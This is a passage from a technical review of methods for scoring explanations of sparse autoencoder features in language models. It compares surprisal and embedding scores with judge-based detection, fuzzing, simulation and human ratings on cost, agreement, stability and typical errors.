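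The fixed description would do the most harm if it were informative about the feature. If it were "Sentences about dogs" and the feature were active on mentions of dogs, an accurate explanation would give the scorer almost no new information. The information values would be near zero for both groups of contexts, and their order would depend mostly on small differences in wording.

"Various unrelated sentences" also has the advantage of describing randomly drawn non-activating contexts fairly well. The information value is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of a text's probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If the scorer's probabilities given z matched the real distribution of activating contexts, and those given z̃ matched the real distribution of non-activating ones, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other ranking could reach a higher AUROC. Real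 language models only approximate these distributions, but this is still a reason to think that a general description is less suitable for hard negatives, which aren't a sample of unrelated text.

Different meaningless texts can affect a model differently. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) uses inputs without meaning to measure and correct a model's bias towards certain answers. The method generates many such inputs and keeps those that a second model, BERT-large, rates as fitting the answer format most naturally. The worst-rated inputs were typically random letters and symbols, and selecting the better ones improved results further. For surprisal scoring, this is a reason to use an ordinary phrase rather than a blank or a string of symbols, either of which would break the pattern of the prompt. It is also a reason to score a sample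 of explanations with several neutral phrases, such as "A mixture of texts", to see how far the results depend on the choice of phrase.

### Earlier uses of the same subtraction

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used PMI to describe neurons in image models. Their method, MILAN, represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. It then searches for the description d with the highest value of

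log p(d | E) − λ log p(d),

where E is the set of images and λ is a weight. An image-captioning model supplies the first probability and a small language model supplies the second. Both learned from about 60,000 descriptions that people had written for 20,000 units. CLIP-Dissect's measure for choosing a neuron's label has the same form and the same purpose.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the effect of the subtraction by comparing MILAN with a version that uses only p(d | E). They measured how closely each version's descriptions agreed with human descriptions. MILAN did better on all four networks, but the margin varied. It scored 0.35 against 0.27 on one network and 0.31 against 0.30 on another.

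MILAN subtracts only part of the amount. With λ at 1, the search avoided common words such as "the" and produced clumsy descriptions, so Hernandez and colleagues set it to 0.2. Surprisal scoring doesn't have this problem, because the explanation is already written and the method measures the probabilities of the contexts. A weight below 1 would harm its rankings by letting part of each passage's difficulty back in.

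Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, add that information is only useful to a model that can extract it. Encrypting a text leaves its mutual information with a label unchanged, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a real model, however, predicting the label becomes much harder. Their measure for a single input x and label y, pointwise V-information, is

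log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y),

where g′ is a model trained to predict labels from inputs, g is the same kind of model trained with an empty input, and V is the family of models to which both belong. The surprisal score has the same structure, with the explanation as the input, the context as the label and the fixed description as the empty input. What it measures is therefore the information that Llama 3.1 70b can use. Two explanations that are equivalent to a linguist, one in technical terms and one in everyday words, can have different information values.

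The value for a single pair can be negative in both methods. In a test of grammatical judgement, the sentence "Wash you!" had a value of −4.6 bits for its label, "not acceptable", so seeing the sentence made the model about 25 times less confident in that label. But V-information can't be negative on average, because its definition uses the best model in the family, and this model could always ignore the input. Surprisal scoring has no such guarantee because it uses one model without further training, and an awkwardly worded explanation can increase the average loss even on activating contexts. The AUROC can still be high if the loss increases more on other contexts.

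Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that how closely the models' values agree depends on the task. The correlations were above 0.80 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on the test of grammatical judgement. Many feature explanations are about grammar, so it would be worth checking whether a second base model gives them similar surprisal scores. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) applies the measure to prompting, which makes it even more similar to surprisal scoring, and mentions earlier work that used the measure to evaluate written reasoning.

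Intervention scoring, another method from Paulo and colleagues, works in the opposite direction. It changes a feature while the model writes, then measures how much the resulting text lowers a scorer's surprisal about the explanation.

### Has anyone revised the method?

Paulo and colleagues thought their setup for surprisal scoring could be improved, and described using the Llama base model as a first approach. When they compared scoring methods, the surprisal score's ranking of explanations was closest to that of the embedding score. But they left surprisal out when they compared explainers and prompts, and used fuzzing, detection and embedding instead because these were quick to compute and easy to interpret. There are therefore no surprisal medians to compare with those for the embedding score.

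Nobody appears to have published a revision or an independent re-test since. Delphi's documentation still includes a surprisal scorer, but later studies of scoring have focused on other methods. Paulo and Belrose compared their new tests with fuzzing and detection. Van der Ben and colleagues used only judged scores and purity, a measure that doesn't involve a language model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) focuses on detection and fuzzing in its account of Delphi.

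*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (October 2026) audited fuzzing and simulation data stored on Neuronpedia. In the fuzzing data it describes, each activating example is a 17-token window with the strongest activation always on the ninth token, so a scorer could exploit that position without using the explanation. Surprisal scoring should be less vulnerable to such cues, because the same passage appears in both losses and much of the effect should cancel. One way to test this would be to score explanations from other features on the same contexts. If their scores were consistently above 0.5, something other than the accuracy of the explanations would be separating the two groups of contexts.

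## How much cheaper are these scores than asking a model to judge?

Embedding scoring takes far less compute than asking a large language model to judge, mainly because the embedding model is small. Surprisal scoring with a 70-billion-parameter model saves much less because the model, although it generates no answers, still has to process every context once with the explanation and once with the fixed description.

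### Prices in 2024

Paulo and colleagues estimated what it would cost to score 100,000 features on 100 contexts each:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70b | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,000 | 0 | about $50 (with an embedding model) | – |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
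| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The embedding figure is easy to reproduce. At 4,000 tokens each, 100,000 features take 400 million tokens, which cost $52 at $0.13 per million. The figure of 4,000 is slightly high, since 100 contexts of 32 tokens make 3,200 and an explanation with its instruction adds perhaps 50.

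Detection costs about 11 times as much as embedding scoring, mostly because it uses more tokens. The judge reads five contexts at a time, so 100 contexts take 20 requests. Each request has about 850 input tokens, of which about 595 are the same instructions and solved examples every time. The judge's answer is only about 12 tokens. The rest of the difference comes from the price per token, which the Llama column implies is about $0.34 per million, compared with $0.13 for embedding.

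The two simulation rows differ in how researchers get the judge's predictions. In the cheaper version, they read all the predictions from the log-probabilities of the prompt's tokens, which providers of the leading closed models don't supply. Without them, the judge has to write out a prediction for every token, and the cost rises to about 30 times that of detection or fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues also report that Claude gave higher simulation scores than Llama, while the two models' fuzzing and detection scores were similar. They therefore think it is fairer to compare simulation with Claude to fuzzing or detection with Llama. In that comparison, even the cheaper version of simulation costs 47 times as much as fuzzing.

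All these figures double for the full test of 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts.

Scoring also costs more than writing the explanations. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing explanations at $200 per million features, whereas detection would cost $5,880 at their prices. The $200 looks low, because the 40 example contexts in each explainer prompt would alone cost about $435 per million features at $0.34 per million tokens, but detection is much more expensive on either figure.

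Other published prices may be for a different number of contexts per feature. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that detection or fuzzing with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cost $125 per million features. That price covers one request per feature, with five contexts. With 100 contexts per feature, the price would be $2,500 per million features, or $250 per 100,000.

### Prices in late 2026

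OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large costs $0.13 per million tokens, the same rate Paulo and colleagues used, so the embedding estimate is still $52. The smaller text-embedding-3-small costs $0.02 per million, which lowers the estimate to $8. Both models are fairly old. OpenAI released them in January 2024, according to its *New embedding models and API updates* (2024).

Small judges have become cheaper over the same period. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes as the company's fastest and most cost-effective current model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If it needs as many tokens as Llama did, detection costs $182 per 100,000 features, with $170 for input and $12 for output. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* gives the July 2026 price of the previous version, GPT-5.6 Luna, as $0.20 per million input tokens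 and $1.20 per million output tokens. At that price, the same work would have cost $369.

The small judge's input now costs less per token than the larger embedding model's. Embedding still costs less overall because it needs fewer tokens. The $182 also depends on the judge answering without reasoning first, which GPT-6 Luna allows. If it wrote 100 tokens of reasoning in each of the 20 requests, the bill would rise by $100.

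Prompt caching can reduce the cost of detection further if many requests begin with the same, long enough text. The provider stores the model's internal state at the end of that text and reuses it. With GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price to read cached tokens and 1.25 times the normal price to store them. The shared text must be at least 1,024 tokens long, and detection's fixed prompt has only about 595.

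Making the prompt longer can lower the cost. Three requests with the short prompt process 1,785 fixed tokens at full price. With a 1,024-token prompt, the fixed tokens cost as much as 1,280 full-price tokens in the first request and about 102 in each of the next two, for a total of about 1,485. The saving grows with every further request, and scoring 100,000 features takes two million requests. OpenAI recommends filling the extra space with useful instructions or examples and checking that results remain stable. For detection, this means comparing scores before and after the change, since more solved examples could alter the judge's answers.

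These are the resulting costs for 100,000 features with 100 contexts each:

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Embedding with text-embedding-3-small | $8 |
| Embedding with text-embedding-3-large | $52 |
| Detection with GPT-6 Luna | $182 |
| Detection with GPT-6 Luna, longer cached prompt | $84 |
| The same, at OpenAI's half-price rates for slower processing | $42 |

The last two rows assume that nearly every request can reuse the stored prompt, which is optimistic because OpenAI keeps it on individual machines and busy traffic can spill over to others. Even so, a researcher who pays by the token can no longer assume that embedding is many times cheaper than a judge, because the price difference depends on which two models they compare.

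### Counting operations

The cost table from Paulo and colleagues does not include surprisal, but the number of arithmetic operations gives an estimate of its cost. For anyone who runs the models on their own hardware, that number is also a better guide than list prices.

How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains the usual rule. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token that a model processes, so

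operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in the attention layers. For a text of T tokens and a model whose internal vectors have D entries, this work increases the compute by a fraction of roughly T/(8D). With detection's 850 tokens per request and Llama 70b's 8,192 entries, the increase is 1.3%, small enough to ignore.

Applied to 100 contexts for one feature, the rule gives these rough estimates, which are not from Paulo and colleagues:

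| Method | Calculation | Operations per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, 400 million parameters | 2 × 4×10⁸ × 4,000 | 3.2×10¹² |
| Detection, 70 billion parameters | 2 × 7×10¹⁰ × 17,240 | 2.4×10¹⁵ |
| Detection with the fixed prompt cached | 2 × 7×10¹⁰ × 5,340 | 7.5×10¹⁴ |
| Surprisal, 70 billion parameters | 2 × 7×10¹⁰ × 6,400 | 9×10¹⁴ |

The 6,400 tokens for surprisal come from processing 100 contexts of 32 tokens twice. On a graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, scoring 100,000 features would take 53 minutes by embedding, about 10 days by surprisal and 28 days by detection, or 9 days with caching.

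By this measure, embedding is about 750 times cheaper than detection without caching, compared with 11 times at the 2024 prices. The ratios differ because the $0.13 rate is high for a model as small as Stella, so running Stella locally should cost much less than $52.

Surprisal's estimated compute is slightly higher than that of detection with caching. This estimate also assumes caching, since it counts only the tokens of the contexts. The scorer's prompt must include the solved examples and a description before each context. If the scorer processes this text once per description and stores the result, the extra compute is small. If it reprocesses the text for every context, and the text is 400 tokens long, it processes 86,400 tokens per feature instead of 6,400. That takes about 1.2×10¹⁶ operations, five times as many as detection without caching. Repetition adds less compute to detection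 because five contexts share each prompt.

Surprisal scoring does avoid generating a written answer. Those 240 tokens account for only 1.4% of detection's operations, but they take a larger share of the time. As an article in ACM Queue explains, a model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but not those of its answer. *Inference Arithmetic* adds that prompt processing is limited by the speed of computation, while generation is limited by the speed of reading from memory. A processor therefore spends much of its time during generation waiting for data, so the number of operations understates the time a judge takes to write its answer.

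EleutherAI found that a compressed version of Llama 3 70b, running on one NVIDIA RTX A6000, took 4.3 seconds to judge five contexts by detection or fuzzing, even with prompt caching. At that speed, judging 100 contexts for each of 100,000 features would take 99 days if the requests ran one after another. Simulation took 74 seconds for five contexts, so the same job would take almost five years, although software that forced the answers into a valid format caused part of the delay. Running many requests at once would shorten both totals.

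### Would a smaller model make surprisal cheap?

The operations rule applies equally to every method, so a smaller scorer would reduce the operations needed for surprisal in proportion to its size. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 1×10¹⁴ operations per feature, a ninth of what a 70-billion-parameter model needs. A model as small as Stella would need 5×10¹², only 1.6 times as many as embedding. Embedding with the 7-billion-parameter model that Paulo and colleagues tried would need about 5.6×10¹³.

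A small scorer may not be good enough, however. When Paulo and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter judge with Llama 3.1 8b, the median fuzzing score for the same explanations fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.70. Surprisal scoring requires a different ability, adjusting predictions to a description, and they report surprisal scores only from the 70-billion-parameter model. They did use the 8-billion-parameter base model for intervention scoring, which also relies on log-probabilities, and it distinguished explanations of a trained autoencoder's features from random explanations. Smaller base models can therefore make some use of this kind of signal. Comparing both models' surprisal scores on a few hundred explanations would show how much accuracy the smaller one loses.

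### What can be reused?

The estimates so far cover one explanation per feature. Researchers often want to compare several, for instance from different explainers or prompts, and the methods then differ even more.

With embedding, each additional explanation of a feature adds only about 50 tokens and a set of dot products that cost almost nothing. A judge has to read every context again for each explanation. Surprisal falls between the two, because the losses with the fixed description stay the same and only the pass with the explanation has to be repeated:

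| Method | Operations for one explanation | Operations for ten explanations of one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, 400 million parameters | 3.2×10¹² | 3.6×10¹² |
| Surprisal, 70 billion parameters | 9×10¹⁴ | 4.9×10¹⁵ |
| Detection, 70 billion parameters, cached | 7.5×10¹⁴ | 7.5×10¹⁵ |

With ten explanations, surprisal becomes cheaper than detection with caching, and embedding costs only about 11% more than with one.

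Researchers can also reuse random non-activating contexts across features. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their dataset. If that means less than 0.1% of tokens, such a feature is active in at most about 3% of random 32-token contexts. Researchers could therefore embed one pool of random contexts and, for each feature, leave out the few that activate it. A pool of 10,000 contexts has 320,000 tokens and costs about four cents to embed at $0.13 per million tokens.

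A larger pool also makes the score more precise. For an unrelated explanation, the standard deviation of the AUROC falls from 0.041 with 100 contexts of each kind to 0.029 with 100 activating and 10,000 non-activating ones. The remaining variation comes almost entirely from the activating contexts. Because all features share the pool, any peculiarity in it affects all their scores, but this matters less as the pool grows.

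The same reasoning applies to activating contexts, since one passage can activate many features. The sample of 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used contains only 312,500 separate passages of 32 tokens. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 contexts each uses 10 million contexts, so the same passages must recur many times. If the passages start at fixed positions, researchers can embed the whole sample once for $1.30 and 100,000 explanations for another $0.65, a total of about $2 instead of $52. Stella's embeddings of all the passages would take about 1.3 gigabytes if stored as 32-bit numbers.

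Sharing passages saves less compute for surprisal scoring. The losses with the fixed description need only one pass over the sample, which cuts that half of the compute to about 3% of what it was. The other half remains because the explanation comes before the context in the prompt and affects every prediction after it, so each pair of explanation and context needs its own calculation. With a 70-billion-parameter scorer, the compute per feature can't fall much below 4.5×10¹⁴ operations unless researchers test fewer contexts.

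## How closely do they agree with judged scores and with people?

Both scores agree fairly well with detection, but only weakly with fuzzing, simulation and human ratings. They agree best with each other.

### Agreement with judged scores

Paulo and colleagues compared all five methods on the same 800 explanations. The features came from four layers of Gemma 2 9b, in the autoencoders with about 131,000 features, and the tests used 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts per feature. These are the Spearman correlations:

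| | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| With each other | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| With detection | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| With fuzzing | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| With simulation | 0.28 | 0.15 |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two methods with a correlation of 0.71 agree on which of two randomly chosen explanations is better about 76% of the time. They agree 59% of the time at a correlation of 0.28 and 55% at 0.15. Unrelated methods would agree 50% of the time.

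With 800 explanations, chance has little effect on these figures. The 95% interval is about 0.67 to 0.74 for the correlation of 0.71, and 0.08 to 0.22 for the correlation of 0.15. However, some of the agreement may come from differences between layers. Explanations of features in the earliest layers tend to get lower fuzzing and detection scores. If two methods both give lower scores to explanations from those layers, their scores will correlate across all four layers even if they disagree within each one.

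### Whole passages and single tokens

Embedding and surprisal scores correlate less with judged scores when the judged task depends more on individual tokens. Detection uses whole passages, as these two scores do, while fuzzing and simulation depend on which tokens are active.

The judged scores also differ from one another. Across 600 explanations, Paulo and colleagues report Pearson correlations of 0.74 between fuzzing and detection, 0.70 between fuzzing and simulation, and only 0.45 between detection and simulation. Embedding and detection correlate at 0.70 in the same data, so detection agrees more closely with embedding than with simulation, even though detection and simulation both rely on a judge.

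These figures also show whether the embedding score has anything in common with fuzzing apart from what both share with detection. The partial correlation of two scores x and y, with a third score z held constant, is

(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Among explanations with the same detection score, those with higher embedding or surprisal scores tend to have slightly lower fuzzing scores (partial correlations of −0.20 for embedding and −0.26 for surprisal). This would make sense if some explanations mostly describe a passage's subject and others mostly describe the active token.

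The partial correlation between embedding and surprisal is still 0.64, so the two scores must share something that detection doesn't measure. Both may depend on how closely an explanation's wording matches the vocabulary of the passages, which would affect both an embedding model and a model predicting the text. If both methods used the same contexts, they may also share the effects of chance in how those contexts were chosen. Either way, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

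Simulation depends mostly on differences between tokens within a passage. Xupeng Chen, in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, calculated how well a predictor would do if it knew only the true average activation of each passage. Its correlation with the true activations averaged 0.29 for 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL and 0.17 for 49 autoencoder features of GPT-2 small. Squaring these values gives the share of the variance between passages, roughly 8% and 3%. The rest is between tokens of the same passage, so a method that gives each passage a single number can't predict it.

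### Would a stronger judge change the result?

A weak judge can also lower these correlations, because its mistakes add errors to the judged score. Simulation is the hardest task, so Paulo and colleagues repeated it on 100 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Llama 3.1 70b. All the correlations with simulation rose slightly:

| | Llama as simulator | Claude as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.14 | 0.21 |
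| Surprisal | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With 100 features, the 95% interval around each of these values extends about 0.2 on either side, which may be why the Llama values are lower than those for 800 explanations. Both columns use the same features, so the comparison between them is more precise than the separate intervals suggest. Still, the better simulator narrows the gap only slightly. Embedding's correlation with detection is more than three times its correlation with Claude's simulation scores.

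Simulation scores also lie close together. For Llama, the middle half fell between 0.28 and 0.32, so a small error can move an explanation past many others in the ranking. But simulation scores correlate with fuzzing scores at 0.70, so the simulation ranking isn't mostly noise.

### Ratings by people

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 explanations on 700 contexts in total, with at least five contexts for each explanation. The raters judged how the explanation related to a given context on a four-point scale:

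1. The explanation is not related to the text.
2. It is vaguely related to the text.
3. It is incomplete, but present in the text.
4. It describes the activation of the tokens.

Each explanation's human score was the average over its contexts. The table below gives each method's Spearman correlation with this score. The 95% intervals are approximate and use Fisher's transformation, with a standard error of 1/√78 for 81 explanations. The last column converts each correlation into the share of pairs of explanations that the method and the raters would put in the same order.

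| Method | Correlation with people | 95% interval | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.56–0.79 | 75% |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.44–0.72 | 71% |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.43–0.72 | 71% |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13–0.52 | 61% |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.11–0.50 | 61% |

Embedding and surprisal are clearly better than guessing, but 81 explanations are far too few to tell which of them agrees more closely with people. The intervals for fuzzing and embedding don't overlap. Those for detection and embedding do, but the overlap understates the evidence for a difference, because both methods scored the same explanations and tend to be wrong about the same ones. A standard test for two correlations that share a variable accounts for this. If embedding and detection correlate at 0.71 here too, detection's advantage over embedding is about 3.6 standard errors. Its advantage over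 surprisal is about 3.0.

If the correlations from the 800 explanations also apply to these 81, the partial correlation with human ratings, again controlling for detection scores, is −0.17 for embedding scores and −0.04 for surprisal scores. Neither is distinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. There is therefore no sign that adding either score to detection would predict human ratings better than detection alone.

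### Does the rating scale favour fuzzing?

The top grade is the only one that mentions tokens. To give it, a rater must know which tokens are active and check that the explanation describes them, which is almost the same task as fuzzing. An explanation that fits the passage but not the active tokens can get at most a 3, and a fuzzing judge should reject it too. This mismatch would not affect the embedding and surprisal scores.

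The scale therefore probably gives fuzzing some advantage, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Simulation depends on tokens even more than fuzzing does, yet its correlation with people is no higher than detection's. Neither detection judges nor embedding models are told which tokens are active, but detection's correlation with people is still 0.59, so the gap between detection and embedding must have another cause. The top grade would best explain the difference between fuzzing and detection, but that difference is only about 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance.

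The choice of contexts may matter more than the grades. The top grade only makes sense where the feature is active, so the raters probably saw activating contexts. If so, they had no opportunity to lower an explanation's grade for also fitting other text. A vague explanation such as "various nouns" might get a 2 or a 3 in every context but an embedding score close to 0.5. This would lower the correlation with the raters' grades for every method that uses non-activating contexts, including detection and fuzzing.

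Paulo and Belrose note that people and models in the earlier study were not doing exactly the same task. When both had to find the odd one out among five passages, the Spearman correlation between human and model scores was 0.85 over 56 features. That is higher than any correlation in the table above, probably in part because the tasks matched.

### How consistent are human ratings?

People don't agree perfectly even on the same task. In the odd-one-out test, two people's scores for 40 features correlated at 0.87, with only three to five trials per feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, so a model's agreement with people can depend a good deal on which people are tested.

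*From Input to Output* (2026), which describes an agent that explains autoencoder features, found almost the same level of agreement between experts. Two interpretability researchers independently rated the plausibility of explanations for 40 features. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.865 and were within one point of each other for 92.5% of features.

Crowd workers are likely to be less consistent. *Beyond Top Activations*, a paper on crowdsourced ratings of explanations, calls the usual methods noisy and costly, and criticises them for testing only the inputs that activate a feature most. Its statistical method for combining ratings needs about a third as many ratings per input to overcome the noise.

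A model can agree with people on nearly every answer but less closely on the scores computed from those answers. For *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, three annotators repeated a judge's task on 30 features and made 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the Pearson correlation between human and model scores was only 0.74. If each annotator covered all 30 features, they made 15 predictions per feature, so one different answer would change a feature's share of correct answers by almost 7 percentage points. When most features have similar scores, a few such differences can change their order.

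### How stable are judged scores?

The judged scores have problems of their own as a standard of comparison. Van der Ben and colleagues measured their stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the conditions change, and close to 0 if the resulting changes in score are much larger than the differences between features. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor and those above 0.75 are good. An estimate can fall slightly below 0 by chance.

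The study used about 250 active features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. These are the results, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus (four) | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| Random draw of examples (five) | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.02, −0.05 |
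| Explainer model (two) | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.86, 0.93 |

Detection and simulation scores barely change when an explanation is reworded, but they change a lot with the corpus and the draw. Averages don't show this instability. Detection's average on Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora, but the ten features with the highest detection or simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as random selections would.

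Low values across corpora don't necessarily mean the scores are faulty, since a good explanation of a feature for computer code can fail on Wikipedia. That reason is less convincing for the instability that van der Ben and colleagues also found between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of web text.

The values for random draws don't carry over directly to the experiments of Paulo and colleagues. Each new draw also led to a new explanation, so the scores changed partly because the explanations did. In addition, detection used only ten activating and ten non-activating passages per feature. For an unrelated explanation, the standard deviation of the AUROC is 0.13 with ten of each and 0.04 with 100 of each. If the small number of passages were the only source of instability, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test k times as long:

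R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With ten times as many passages, detection's 0.18 on Pythia would rise to 0.68, and its 0.07 on Apertus to 0.43.

The correlations from Paulo and colleagues also suggest that their judged scores were more stable than this table implies. A score that was mostly noise could not correlate at 0.71 with embedding scores or at 0.69 with human ratings. Van der Ben and colleagues studied only whether scores are consistent, not whether they measure interpretability, and a consistent score can still be wrong in the same way every time.

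### Scoring well without the explanation

Chen found a problem of this second kind in the fuzzing data on Neuronpedia. In 1,001 scoring runs on 500 random features of GPT-2 small, 91.3% of the activating examples had their strongest activation on the ninth token, so that token was usually marked. It was almost never marked in the non-activating examples. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the explanation or the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that judged the same examples.

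Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code. If the marks in non-activating examples were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880 and no longer be clearly better than the judges. A second rule, which used only the number of marks and not their positions, scored 0.969. Non-activating examples had 3.6 marks on average, and activating ones had 1.9.

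Such rules show that a high fuzzing score doesn't require a good explanation, but not that the judges used these cues. Their answers on the few examples where the ninth-token rule is wrong suggest that they didn't use that one. Each judge saw 11 activating examples with no mark on the ninth token, and the three judges correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. They also rejected all five non-activating examples with a mark there. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. Judges tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule was also more accurate, with Spearman correlations of about 0.3, which could mean that they used the cue or just that features active on few tokens are easier to judge.

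A cue matters for correlations only if it changes the order of the explanations. Chen tested this with simulation scores for 49 features, using a commercial model called Jev. The scores averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on passages cut at random positions, but the rankings of the features on the two sets of passages had a correlation of 0.73. The test didn't show that the cue had reordered the features, though with one scorer and 49 features it could have missed a partial reordering.

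Embedding and surprisal agree better with detection than with any other judged score. Rules based on marks can't affect detection, because its passages have no marks.

EleutherAI pointed out in 2024 that simulation has a different weakness, a bias towards recall. Given the overly broad "stop" explanation, a simulator could mark every occurrence of the word and still get a high correlation. So disagreement with simulation is not always evidence against the other score.

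### What noise can and can't explain

Random errors in either of two measures lower the correlation between them. If R_x and R_y are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of each one's variance that isn't random error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_x R_y).

If human ratings of explanations have a reliability of 0.6, even a score that perfectly matches what people think on average will correlate with those ratings at only √0.6, or about 0.77. Some of the gap between 0.32 and 1 is therefore due to noise in the ratings.

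Noise in the human ratings can't explain the gap between embedding's correlation of 0.32 and fuzzing's 0.69, because Paulo and colleagues compared all five methods with the same ratings. Noise lowers every correlation by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratios. It also can't be very large, because fuzzing could reach 0.69 only if the reliability of the ratings were at least 0.69², or 0.48, leaving aside sampling error. Even at that minimum, embedding's correlation with noise-free ratings would be only 0.32/0.69, or 0.46, while fuzzing's would be 1.

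Noise in the fuzzing scores lowers their correlation with people's judgments, so if fuzzing is as unstable as van der Ben and colleagues found, its true advantage over embedding is larger than the observed one and harder to explain.

Random error in the embedding scores, the remaining possible cause, explains little of the gap. To explain all of it, the scores' reliability would have to be about (0.32/0.69)², or 0.22. With 100 contexts of each kind, the choice of contexts adds a standard deviation of about 0.04 to each score. The scores of different explanations have a standard deviation of about 0.17, estimated from their interquartile range of 0.57 to 0.80. The reliability is therefore about 1 − 0.04²/0.17², or 0.94, and correcting for it raises the correlation with people only from 0.32 to 0.33.

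Random error in the surprisal scores is harder to estimate without figures for their spread. But surprisal scores have a correlation of 0.79 with embedding scores, so the reliability of the surprisal scores must be at least 0.62 if the two scores' errors are independent. Correcting for a reliability of 0.62 would raise surprisal's correlation with people from 0.34 to 0.43, which is still well below fuzzing's.

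The formula assumes that the two measures' errors are unrelated, but shared errors can raise the correlation. For example, if clearly marked tokens made an explanation seem more convincing to both the raters and the fuzzing judge, the two would agree more than they should. A better comparison would give people the same task as the embedding model. They would read an explanation and rank unmarked activating and non-activating contexts by how well each one fits, and the AUROC of that ranking would be the human score.

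## Which explanations do they misjudge, and why?

Embedding and surprisal scores are likely to overrate explanations that share words or a subject with the activating contexts, and to underrate accurate descriptions of grammar or of single words. Both scores can also overrate explanations that are too broad, because random non-activating contexts contain few counterexamples.

### Two disagreements with simulation

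Paulo and colleagues describe two explanations whose embedding and simulation scores differ sharply. A feature in layer 24 of Gemma 2 9b is active on the word "plus". Its explanation starts with "Prevalence of logical operators and conjunctions in text" and later mentions simple addition. In a sentence about the cost of a unit "plus installation and construction costs", the simulator correctly marked only "plus". The explanation's simulation score was 0.73, but its embedding score was 0.43, and about three quarters of random explanations get a higher embedding score than that.

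The other activating sentences include one about homemade potato bread and a headline about a Wonder Woman comic. They share no subject, and none resembles a description of logical operators. The low score is still partly fair, because most 32-token passages contain "and", "or" or "but". Read literally, the explanation therefore also fits most non-activating contexts.

The opposite happened with a feature in layer 16. Its explanation is about verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or "indicate direction, movement, or progression". The embedding score was 0.74 and the simulation score 0.04. In a passage about someone who has "three months to close down", the simulator missed the real activation in "to close down" and marked "waited" and a later "to" instead. Paulo and colleagues note that most of the activating sentences mention motion, which was enough for the embedding model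 to match them to the explanation. The explanation would therefore help a reader find passages where the feature activates, but not the specific words it activates on.

These cases were chosen as illustrations and have no reported surprisal scores, so they don't show how common such errors are. Research on search engines and language models suggests three likely causes: shared words, the small weight of the active token, and abstract wording. Nearly all of that research used other tasks, and nobody appears to have tested its findings on feature explanations.

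### Shared words

Many embedding models favour exact word matches. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested this with questions about facts in Wikipedia articles. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", they compared two passages containing the answer, one with the name "Seyhun" and the other with "Houshang Seyhoun". Across 250 questions, the models gave higher scores to passages with the matching form of the name. The paired t-statistics for two leading models were 14.4 and 16.6, where anything above about 2 is significant. Repeating the name also raised the score.

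An explanation that quotes the feature's words probably gets the same advantage. But Fayyaz and colleagues studied names in search questions, and names may matter more in a search than ordinary words do in a description.

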